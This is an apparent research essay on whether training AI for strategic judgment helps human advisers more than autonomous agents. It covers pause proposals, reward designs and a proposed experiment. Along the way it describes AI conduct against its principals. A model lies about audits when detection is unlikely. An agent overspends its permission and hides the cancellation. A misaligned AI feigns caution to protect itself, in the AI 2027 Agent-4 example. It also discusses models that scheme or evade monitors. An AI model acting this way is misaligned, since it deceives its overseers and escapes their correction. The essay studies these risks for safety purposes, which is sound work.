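If agents become good strategists, they may use that skill to avoid danger. Wei Dai, who earlier questioned whether judgment can outpace general capability, made this argument in February 2026 in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. The argument concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

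Dai suggests that sufficiently competent AI systems may realize that this process is too dangerous because they aren't good enough at alignment (making an AI pursue what people want it to), philosophy or strategy to manage it. They could then help people arrange a worldwide pause. The plan would suit someone who is fairly confident about AI systems near human level but worried about what those systems would build.

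He had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, so that it could help solve the problems that a transition to advanced AI would raise. As with philosophy, feedback on strategy is rare and training depends on human evaluation. But he thinks AI's strategic ability may be significantly easier to improve, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and developers can build on simpler strategic skills that are easier to train.

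Dai doesn't want to rely on AI systems refusing to do the work, because they may not be competent enough to see why they should refuse, just as many people continue to work on AI capabilities. He also thinks a company would regard refusal as a fault, which it could probably correct with ordinary training or controls. He would rather have AI systems work with people by advising them and arguing for a pause, although the same powers of persuasion could serve a worse cause.

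He adds an important condition. If the AI systems aren't aligned, making them better strategists could help them take over. Suppose strategic skill would do g units of good in aligned agents and l units of harm in misaligned ones. With a probability p that the agents are aligned, improving their strategy is worthwhile on average only if:

p > l/(g + l)

If better judgment would do nine times as much harm in a misaligned model as good in an aligned one, the model must be more than 90% likely to be aligned for the expected good to outweigh the expected harm. A developer who can't tell whether its models are aligned has no sound basis for claiming that level of confidence.

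The objections in the discussion mostly concern whether good judgment would lead to a pause. One commenter argued that many people already understand the danger but can't get the world to coordinate. AI systems might succeed only because they had taken over, perhaps with little ability to treat people mercifully as they did.

An example with invented payoffs shows how far good advice could help AI companies coordinate. Two companies each choose whether to race or pause. A company gets 10 if both pause, 4 if both race and 1 if it pauses alone. If it expects 12 from racing alone, it does better to race whatever its rival does. Suppose a good adviser convinces it that racing alone is worth only 8, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. The company then does better to pause if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to pause.

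So strategic advice can help in this example by correcting a company's view of what it would win, but the company also needs a reason to expect its rival to pause. Ben Goldhaber, the advocate of AI advisers who answered Dai's earlier question, addressed this in his reply to the proposal. He thinks people could coordinate on avoiding an "intelligence explosion" if they trusted their AI advisers, and if those advisers used reliable methods and had enough in common to trust one another's reasoning. Under those conditions, the advisers would recommend restraint only if the danger were real.

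Goldhaber expects strategic competence to improve mostly along with general capability, but he thinks shared trust needs deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. Another commenter thinks better general reasoning would be enough for an AI to recommend slowing down, without much strategic skill. If they are right, training for strategy adds little to what ordinary progress will bring, and money would do more good spent on making advice trustworthy.

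Companies could also train their models not to give the warning. One commenter feared that developers would use reinforcement learning until their models were strongly biased against assessing the risk accurately. Such a model might sincerely report that self-improvement is safe. Scoring forecasts against outcomes would normally correct this bias, but a catastrophe would come too late to be useful in training.

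An AI might also judge the danger by its own goals. A misaligned AI has a reason to fear a successor that doesn't share its aims, so it could support a pause until it knew how to make the successor loyal to itself. One commenter cited *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about rapid AI progress, in which a system called Agent-4 holds back research that could be used to replace it until it has solved this problem. Another commenter suspected that an AI could improve itself a lot at little risk to itself. People could therefore mistake a misaligned AI's temporary caution for concern about them.

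### Tools for groups of people

In a 2025 post about past mistakes in AI safety, Dai had already called improving AI's strategic skill "even more of a double-edged blade" than improving its philosophical skill. He considered better human strategic thinking more reliably good but saw no obvious way to achieve it. A commenter replied that people could reduce the tradeoff by deliberately building AI tools to improve the strategic competence of human groups. The commenter thought this aim sounded only subtly different but would lead people to build quite different things.

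The first practical change would be in the product. A general strategist takes a goal and returns a plan, which an agent can carry out. A tool for a group might instead show a cabinet which assumptions its ministers disagree about, or which of last year's forecasts were wrong. Forethought imagines tools that track where claims come from and how reliable they are, and that improve forecasting and scenario planning. A record of ministers' disagreements would be of little use to an agent except for negotiating with the ministers or manipulating them.

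The second change would be in how developers improve the product. If they train a more strategic model, anyone with access to that model can still use it to run an agent. Better records, displays and procedures for meetings can help people without any change to the model. Calling the product a tool for groups therefore reduces the tradeoff only if developers put much of their effort into the parts other than the model.

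Improving human strategy isn't automatically safe either. In the same discussion, another commenter argued that geniuses had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so having more of them would mainly speed everything up. A cabinet could also use excellent planning tools to plan an arms race. Who uses the tool matters as much as the tool itself, and a treaty body that monitors several rival companies would be a better user than one of those companies trying to win.

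### Knowing and refraining

Dai's condition about alignment depends on the difference between what an agent knows and what it tends to do. A forecasting reward trains the agent to predict the consequences of its actions, but gives it no credit for refraining from harmful ones.

Better forecasts can even make a badly disposed agent behave worse. Suppose an agent gains 10 by falsely reporting that it checked the storeroom, and loses 50 if someone catches it. With a probability c of being caught, the lie is worth:

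10(1 − c) − 50c = 10 − 60c

Lying benefits the agent when c, the chance of being caught, is below one in six. An agent that knows only that auditors catch 30% of lies on average will never lie. If better training improves its forecasts and it learns that auditors catch 5% of lies on weekends and 55% on weekdays, with half of the orders falling on each, it will start lying on weekends.

An agent that won't lie even when lying would help it could use the same forecast to warn the hospital that weekend audits are weak. Accurate forecasts also help well-meaning agents avoid accidents, such as an order that uses up the money for other medicines, because knowledge may be all these agents lack.

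This also limits deterrence, which Barak and Edelman list with prevention and alignment as the three traditional ways of restraining bad actors. Deterrence works partly because people overestimate their chance of being caught. A well-calibrated agent wouldn't, so auditors would have to make detection likely in every case that matters, not just on average.

Rewards for forecasting may still shape an agent's dispositions indirectly. Barak and Edelman argue that a model trained to maximize its reward on each task separately has no reason to sacrifice one task for later ones. For example, a coding model trained this way wouldn't write a faulty test now so that it could pass more easily next month. They admit that long-term goals could emerge by accident, but they think preventing this would be easier than aligning a system built to pursue such goals. Scoring each forecast separately would therefore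 give a model little reason to develop long-term aims, but it wouldn't remove aims the model had acquired elsewhere.

Developers therefore have to test how an agent behaves as well as what it knows. Suppose the hospital's agent may buy only saline, but cancels an order for gloves to free up money. If it misunderstood its permission, better judgment could fix the problem. If it knew it had no permission and canceled the order anyway, better judgment might only help it choose a cancellation that nobody would notice. Testers can try to tell these cases apart by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the agent may cancel the gloves. If it correctly answers no, a misunderstanding is a less likely explanation.

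The distinction matters most when people let AI make strategic decisions for them. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers handing AI nearly all the work of developing its successors, managing other risks and choosing strategy. For this to go well, the AI systems must not be scheming against people. Redwood also thinks the safest time to hand over is when AI is only slightly more capable than the work requires. Capability beyond that point adds to the danger if people are wrong about the AI's goals.

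Who gains the judgment and whether the agents are aligned combine to give four likely outcomes:

| | People gain the judgment | Agents gain the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents are aligned** | People choose better goals for agents and see dangers sooner, but agents still make honest mistakes | Agents make fewer honest mistakes and may warn against reckless projects, though companies can ignore them |
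| **Agents are not aligned** | People are better at noticing and restraining harmful agents | Agents are better at getting what they want and at avoiding detection |

The bottom-left outcome is harder to reach than it looks if the same model serves as both adviser and agent. If that model is misaligned, people would be asking it how to restrain its own copies, and it could give bad advice on that question while giving excellent advice on everything else.

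## What a training signal that favors advisers would look like

A differential signal has to raise the quality of assisted human decisions (H), relative to what agents achieve alone (G), by more than ordinary training does. A developer can try to increase the gain in H, reduce the gain in G, or both. The signal's value also depends on whether companies would have produced the same gain anyway, and whether people benefit while they still have important decisions to make. The developer also has to know that people are making better decisions and haven't just become more confident.

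### Five conditions

These requirements give five conditions for a good signal:

- *Decision:* the reward depends on what a person decides after getting the advice.
- *Reuse:* developers can't easily reuse what the model learns in an agent's planner or in a judge model.
- *Neglect:* companies wouldn't supply the signal soon anyway.
- *Timing:* people get the benefit before agents do.
- *Persuasion:* the model earns nothing just for getting people to agree with it.

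Many rewards that sound collaborative fail the decision condition. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to anticipate how a user will respond. The reward combines task performance with a penalty for the number of turns and message length. An assistant that asked one good question and then finished the whole task would score very well, even though it left the user nothing to decide.

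Reuse is hard to prevent because skill at comparing options helps anyone who has to choose. *Best-of-Q* (2026) describes a scorer that ranks the actions a web-browsing agent is considering. A scorer trained on other websites still helped the agent book flights, although it needed more data to do as well. Even social skills can carry over, because an agent's teammates can be other agents. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards models for individual statements and requests to each other, as well as for the choices in their private answers. On seven collaboration tasks outside the training, three models' total scores rose by 0.36, 2.50 and 8.21 points out of 700. These gains average about one point per task at most, so this skill has carried over only slightly.

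Forecasting doesn't meet the neglect condition, because companies are already competing to improve it. According to *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), general capability may matter most for forecasting, although the choice of method also matters. If so, companies improve forecasting whenever they build better general models. Forethought's appendices suggest looking for work that the market rewards poorly, and also for work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input.

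The timing condition is hard to meet when one model serves as both adviser and agent. People get a head start only if the developer releases the adviser first or improves something that agents don't use. Which people get access early also matters. Finnveden argues in his Forethought essay on AI for epistemics that if these tools become powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may all need them at about the same time so they can check each other.

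In a small experiment, *CollabBench* (2026) found that rewarding a model for its emotional tone made people find it much more trustworthy but made little difference to how efficiently they worked. Fifteen people worked on simulated tasks with three versions of the model: the original, one trained to collaborate, and one trained to collaborate and also rewarded for its emotional tone. Both trained versions helped people finish in fewer steps than the original did. Finnveden's Forethought essay suggests a better test: asking people questions about a topic after they have discussed related topics with an AI. If they do worse than people who haven't talked to it, the AI may be misleading them.

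### How the candidates score

No candidate meets all five conditions:

| Candidate | Decision | Reuse | Neglect | Timing | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically resolved forecasting questions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Uplift rewards with real people | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
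| Targets that limit harm to people's correct answers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictors built not to act | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Datasets licensed for advisory use only | Depends on the data | No | Partly | While users obey the license | Depends on the data |
| Systems built around existing models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Large sets of forecasting questions score worst, even though they are the most developed candidate. The outcome determines the reward whether or not anyone reads the forecast, and an agent can use the resulting skill immediately. Han and colleagues found that training improved forecasts in most subject areas, which they took as a sign of better research and reasoning in general. That breadth helps forecasting, but it also makes the skill more useful to agents. The only condition these questions clearly meet is the one on persuasion,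 because a persuasive forecast can't change whether a port reopens.

Forecasting questions may be useful for studying how people respond to advice, and Finnveden proposes using ones that resolve in one to twelve months. Researchers could give 400 people a question about a port closure, show half of them a comparison with earlier closures and the other half a list of the repairs still needed, and see which group forecast better. After many such questions, they could reward a model for using the kinds of argument that had helped. Because long-range forecasts have no outcomes to train on yet, Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand and apply elsewhere, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work.

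He would also have a second team train AI advisers to mislead people as subtly as possible. If people accepted terrible forecasts from these advisers, it would be unsafe to assume they could detect a scheming AI. People could use the results to learn to spot manipulation, but a dishonest developer would also learn which tricks work. This research is urgent because people already know last year's news, while a developer may be able to hide it from a new model.

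An uplift reward, which scores a model on how much it improves a person's decision, meets the decision condition by definition. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, a reward based on real people's choices led to much better human decisions than a reward for the model's own verdict. But some of the hints may have conveyed the model's verdict, which an agent could also use. An uplift reward discourages false persuasion only where somebody knows the right answer, and companies may prefer to reward satisfaction because it is easier to sell.

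### Protecting answers that people already have right

Advice can help people who would have been wrong and harm people who would have been right. If h is the share of decisions a person gets right alone, then:

gain in accuracy = (1 − h) × recovery rate − h × loss rate

The recovery rate is the share of a person's wrong answers that advice corrects, and the loss rate is the share of their right answers that it turns wrong. For someone who is right 70% of the time, a recovery rate of 30% and a loss rate of 5% raise accuracy by 5.5 points. If the loss rate is 15% instead, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The loss rate matters more for people who are already accurate, because they have more right answers to lose.

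*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to control both kinds of error. The person and the AI each list the answers they consider possible, then discuss and revise their lists. The user sets one limit on how often the AI may leave out a right answer the person already had, and another on how often it may fail to supply one the person lacked.

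The method doesn't train a model. It adjusts two thresholds, one for each kind of error, that determine how unlikely an answer can be and still appear in the AI's set. After each problem, someone reveals the right answer, and each threshold changes by this rule, with a floor of zero:

new threshold = old threshold + step size × (error − target)

The error is 1 if the AI broke the rule and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, an error raises the threshold by 0.095, so the AI's next sets include more answers. Each problem without an error lowers the threshold by 0.005. Nineteen problems without an error therefore cancel out one error, which holds the long-run error rate to about one in twenty. Without making any assumptions about how people behave, Noorani and colleagues prove that the average error rate can exceed the target by only a small amount, which shrinks as the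 number of problems grows.

In the test, 50 people counted shapes in cluttered images. Each person saw an image for one second and guessed a range of three numbers, then saw the AI's set, looked at the image again for half a second and revised the guess. Over 1,000 interactions, the method kept error rates near their targets. In the version with a 5% harm target, people abandoned a correct guess 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included the right number and 35.3% of the time when it didn't. In another version, people who had been wrong found the right number 35.8% of the time if the AI's set included it and 6.4% if it didn't.

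Difficult images could mislead the AI and the person separately, so these figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Comparing versions of the AI gives more convincing evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People whose AI had a looser harm target abandoned more correct guesses, and people whose AI had a stricter target for supplying missing answers recovered more often. The study had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI helped people overall.

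An agent working alone has little use for thresholds that depend on a person's first guess, though another AI can take the person's place. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini played a doctor, and its diagnoses improved when the targets were stricter. The method also needs a list of possible answers and somebody to reveal the right one soon, so it would suit a hospital diagnosis better than a ten-year strategy. A developer could turn the same two errors into a training reward that heavily penalizes each lost correct answer, but Noorani and colleagues didn't test this.

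### Predictors built not to act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work. The proposal divides agency into intelligence, goals and the range of available actions. A Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only return probabilities. One part would generate causal explanations of what people have observed. Another would use those explanations to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

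*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training such a predictor on data that separate facts from claims. If a supplier writes that saline deliveries will be normal, the data would record only that the supplier wrote this. The predictor has to estimate separately whether deliveries will be normal, which should discourage it from just imitating what people say.

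The training must also never reward a prediction for its effects after people use it. The predictor can learn that a warning would make the hospital order more saline, but it gets no credit for causing the order. The main safety result is that:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ concentration × rarity

Rarity is the largest share of predictors that could be dangerous among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favors any of them. Concentration is how much training could increase that share by accident. As an invented example, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, but they haven't measured them for a working system, and they describe the data processing only as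 a list of requirements.

Bengio and colleagues' rule about effects conflicts with the decision condition. An uplift reward rewards a model for advice that changed what somebody did, and they think rewards for effects on people encourage a model to steer the world without anyone having asked it to. One possible compromise is to train the predictor on fixed data and a separate presenter to explain its conclusions, rewarding only the presenter for people's decisions. The presenter could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to show.

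A predictor without goals may also influence events. If it forecasts a saline shortage, hospitals may stockpile saline and cause one, but if it forecasts a normal winter, they may order as usual and avoid one. Either forecast would then be correct. Bengio and colleagues would have a separate program choose between such forecasts, using explicit rules that people can audit.

The predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have another program carry out each answer, and report what happened. The proposed defense is a guardrail, a copy of the predictor that estimates the chance of harm and blocks a question or answer if the chance is too high. But even a perfect guardrail would let a harmless purchasing agent use the predictor and benefit from its judgment.

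Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the predictor's own motives and don't prevent its use inside an agent. The design therefore does little to favor advisers over agents. Its advantage is that people could ask a system with no stake in the result how to restrain other AI systems. That would be very useful if the developer's other models might be misaligned.

### Licenses and systems around the model

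A hospital network could license its purchasing records to AI developers on the condition that they use the records to train only advisers. The license would have to cover the trained model as well as the records, since anyone could put the model in an agent loop later. It would also have to define advice, because a manager who approves 200 AI-recommended orders with one click has technically made every decision.

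Enforcement would probably be the main problem. Suppose a company would gain £10 million by breaking the license and has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to be more than £200 million to make a violation unprofitable on average. Licenses could still work for a few large developers that already submit to audits, but a license can't make the knowledge itself less useful to an agent.

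Systems built around existing models can favor people more reliably if they address the ways people misuse advice. A program could ask the hospital manager for an estimate before showing the AI's, and point out which evidence the manager and the AI had both counted. Groups can also divide up the evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a study in which forecasters who each received different evidence revised their views more substantively and followed each other less than forecasters who all saw the same evidence.

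A panel of AI models that debate a forecast is another system built around models, but an agent can consult the panel too. Whether a system favors advisers therefore depends on what it does. Durability is also a problem, since Forethought expects in its appendices that improvements tailored to one model will become obsolete sooner than well-curated datasets.

### A decisive experiment

An experiment could determine whether a particular signal favors advisers. Researchers would take one base model and compare three versions of it:

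- a judgment version, trained with a reward for helping people make correct decisions;
- an agent version, trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary agent tasks;
- the base model with no further training.

They would then randomly assign people to get advice from one version or to decide alone. The questions should be new and have answers that the researchers know but the participants don't, such as how much saline each of several hospitals needed last winter. Each version would also make the same decisions alone, so H and G would both be measured as the share of correct decisions. Separate tests of longer agent work, such as fixing software or managing a simulated storeroom, would show whether the training had wider effects.

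The relative test would compare how much each of the two trained versions gained over the base model. These invented results, in percentage points, would support different conclusions:

| Judgment version (H, G) | Agent version (H, G) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +6, +3 | +2, +10 | The signal clearly favors advisers |
| +6, +14 | +4, +10 | Agents get nearly the full benefit, as the worry predicts |
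| +4, +2 | +5, +10 | The signal passes the relative test, but ordinary agent training helps people more |

The last result would matter most to someone who fears capable agents as such, because people would get almost as much help while agents would gain far less. Someone who only wants people to decide better would do better with ordinary training. The signal wouldn't be worthless even under the second result. Forethought's appendices would weigh the benefit of getting the advice sooner against having less time to prepare for advanced AI.

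The researchers should then test reuse directly by giving the judgment version and the base model the same agent training, and by using each as a judge to train new agents. If the judgment version produces much better agents, a small gain for agents in the first stage would have understated how much the signal helps them.

The human part is affordable. Detecting a difference between 60% and 64% accuracy by conventional statistical standards would take about 2,300 independent decisions per group. If each person makes twenty decisions, and a person's results are slightly correlated, each group would need about 225 people, or 900 in all. Comparing the two ratios would take more people, because all four gains are uncertain.

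### Studies that come close

The image experiment in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* has the closest design, because it reports accuracy both with and without a person. People alone classified 65.1% of the images correctly. The experiment compared a standard classifier with one trained to be strong where people are weak:

| Classifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a person |
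|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |

Compared with standard training, complementary training made the AI about nine points worse alone but made the human-AI pair nearly one point better. Supporters of augmentation hope for this pattern, and it is consistent with a finding in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a weaker forecaster can add more to a group than a stronger one if it makes different mistakes. But the pair's gain is small, and the researchers estimated people's behavior from a pilot study instead of testing the finished classifiers with people. The classifiers also only labeled images, so they can't do an agent's work.

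Other studies cover only part of the experiment. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people compared an original assistant with two trained versions and preferred the one trained with a learned simulation of users, but the study didn't measure whether they decided well. The *CollabBench* experiment measured steps and ratings, and neither of its trained versions had ordinary agent training.

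The evidence about what the agent version would gain is better. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. The model improved significantly across six outside benchmarks. The researchers compared its work before and after training and concluded that it had mainly learned to finish tasks, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. That habit is probably more useful to an agent than to someone asking for advice.

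In *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 2,000 simulated tasks raised scores on two agent benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while scores in mathematics, science and other areas held steady or rose modestly. If the quality of advice also changed little, a judgment signal could beat agent training on the relative test even if it helped people only a little.

The gains from agent training don't always carry over to new environments, however. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training in one environment often lowered success in others, and *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents improved strongly in their training environment but were sensitive to a change of environment. A fair experiment should therefore train the agent version in several environments. Otherwise the judgment signal might do better only because the agent version was trained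 too narrowly.

Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a different base model, because a reward that improves one model may make another worse. *CollabSciReM* (2026) applied a reward for scientific conversations to two small models. On a benchmark of problems solved over several turns, one model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 69.6%, while the other's fell from 47.1% to 36.9%.

### Leaks, costs and adoption

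A signal that passes this test could still lose its advantage once other developers obtain the model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends a benign form of this, using a general non-agentic AI to generate data for training a narrow one. A competitor could also send a public adviser thousands of questions and train an agent on its recommendations. An adviser that gives evidence instead of verdicts would reveal less, but the evidence would still be useful for training.

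Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, make this even easier. Users can put the model in an agent loop or give it more agent training, and the developer can't take it back. Keeping the weights private would slow this down, but it would also leave one company in control of advice that many people rely on. Forethought wants tools that outsiders can inspect, so people can tell which ones deserve trust. Independent auditors could inspect a private model, but this works only if people trust the auditors.

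A training signal that leaks to agents can still be useful if the leak takes long enough. Suppose a treaty negotiation will take a year and competitors need eighteen months to copy the adviser's judgment into agents. The signal passes the early test for that negotiation, even if agents eventually gain the same judgment. If copying takes two months, the developer has mostly paid for better agents. Nobody has measured how long copying judgment takes, so any plan that depends on the delay is a gamble.

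Human data are expensive, but developers can train a network to predict people's choices instead of paying a person to score every piece of advice. If training used 5,000 questions, with eight pieces of advice for each and ten people judging the effect of each piece, the 400,000 judgments would cost £200,000 at 50 pence each. The Reddit experiment trained such a network with only about 21,000 judgments, which would cost about £11,000 at the same price. Decisions by doctors or ministers would cost far more, and the network might become unreliable as the advice became less like anything people had seen.

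The expense also helps meet the neglect condition, because companies will prefer cheaper rewards. Donors could pay for data that companies consider a poor investment. Forethought also suggests gathering some kinds of data as people work, for example by recording researchers' internal discussions. These recordings would be cheap, but they would be as useful for training agents to do research as for training advisers to help with it.

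The strongest objection is that the money would do more good if donors spent it on adoption and trust. The total benefit of an adviser is roughly:

share of decisions made with it × average gain per decision

If managers use an adviser for 10% of their decisions and gain four points each time, the average gain over all their decisions is 0.4 points. Doubling either use or the gain per decision would raise that average to 0.8. Greater use adds nothing directly to what agents can do, so spending on adoption could pass even the strict test. Holstein and colleagues reduced overreliance by changing only what people earned for different choices.

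Finnveden considers work on spreading AI's findings and on appropriate trust in AI no less important than work on improving AI's abilities. He wrote more about abilities only because of how his essay came about, though he thinks technical projects are somewhat more ready to start.

But wider adoption helps only if the advice improves people's decisions. If an adviser talks people out of right answers more often than it corrects wrong ones, wider use does more harm. People may also trust an adviser for the wrong reasons, as they did with the emotionally warmer assistant in *CollabBench*. Donors therefore need to measure how much a tool improves the average decision before they promote it.

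Public testing is a good first use of the money because it serves both aims. Forethought thinks that groups with limited funds could evaluate tools more cheaply than they could build them, and that these evaluations would improve larger developers' incentives. For tools that already help, donors should then pay to train users and make the tools easier to use at work. New training signals are a better investment where people would use an adviser but existing advisers don't improve their decisions. The tests would show which problem a hospital or ministry has, and the records of people's decisions could later supply the reward for training new advisers.
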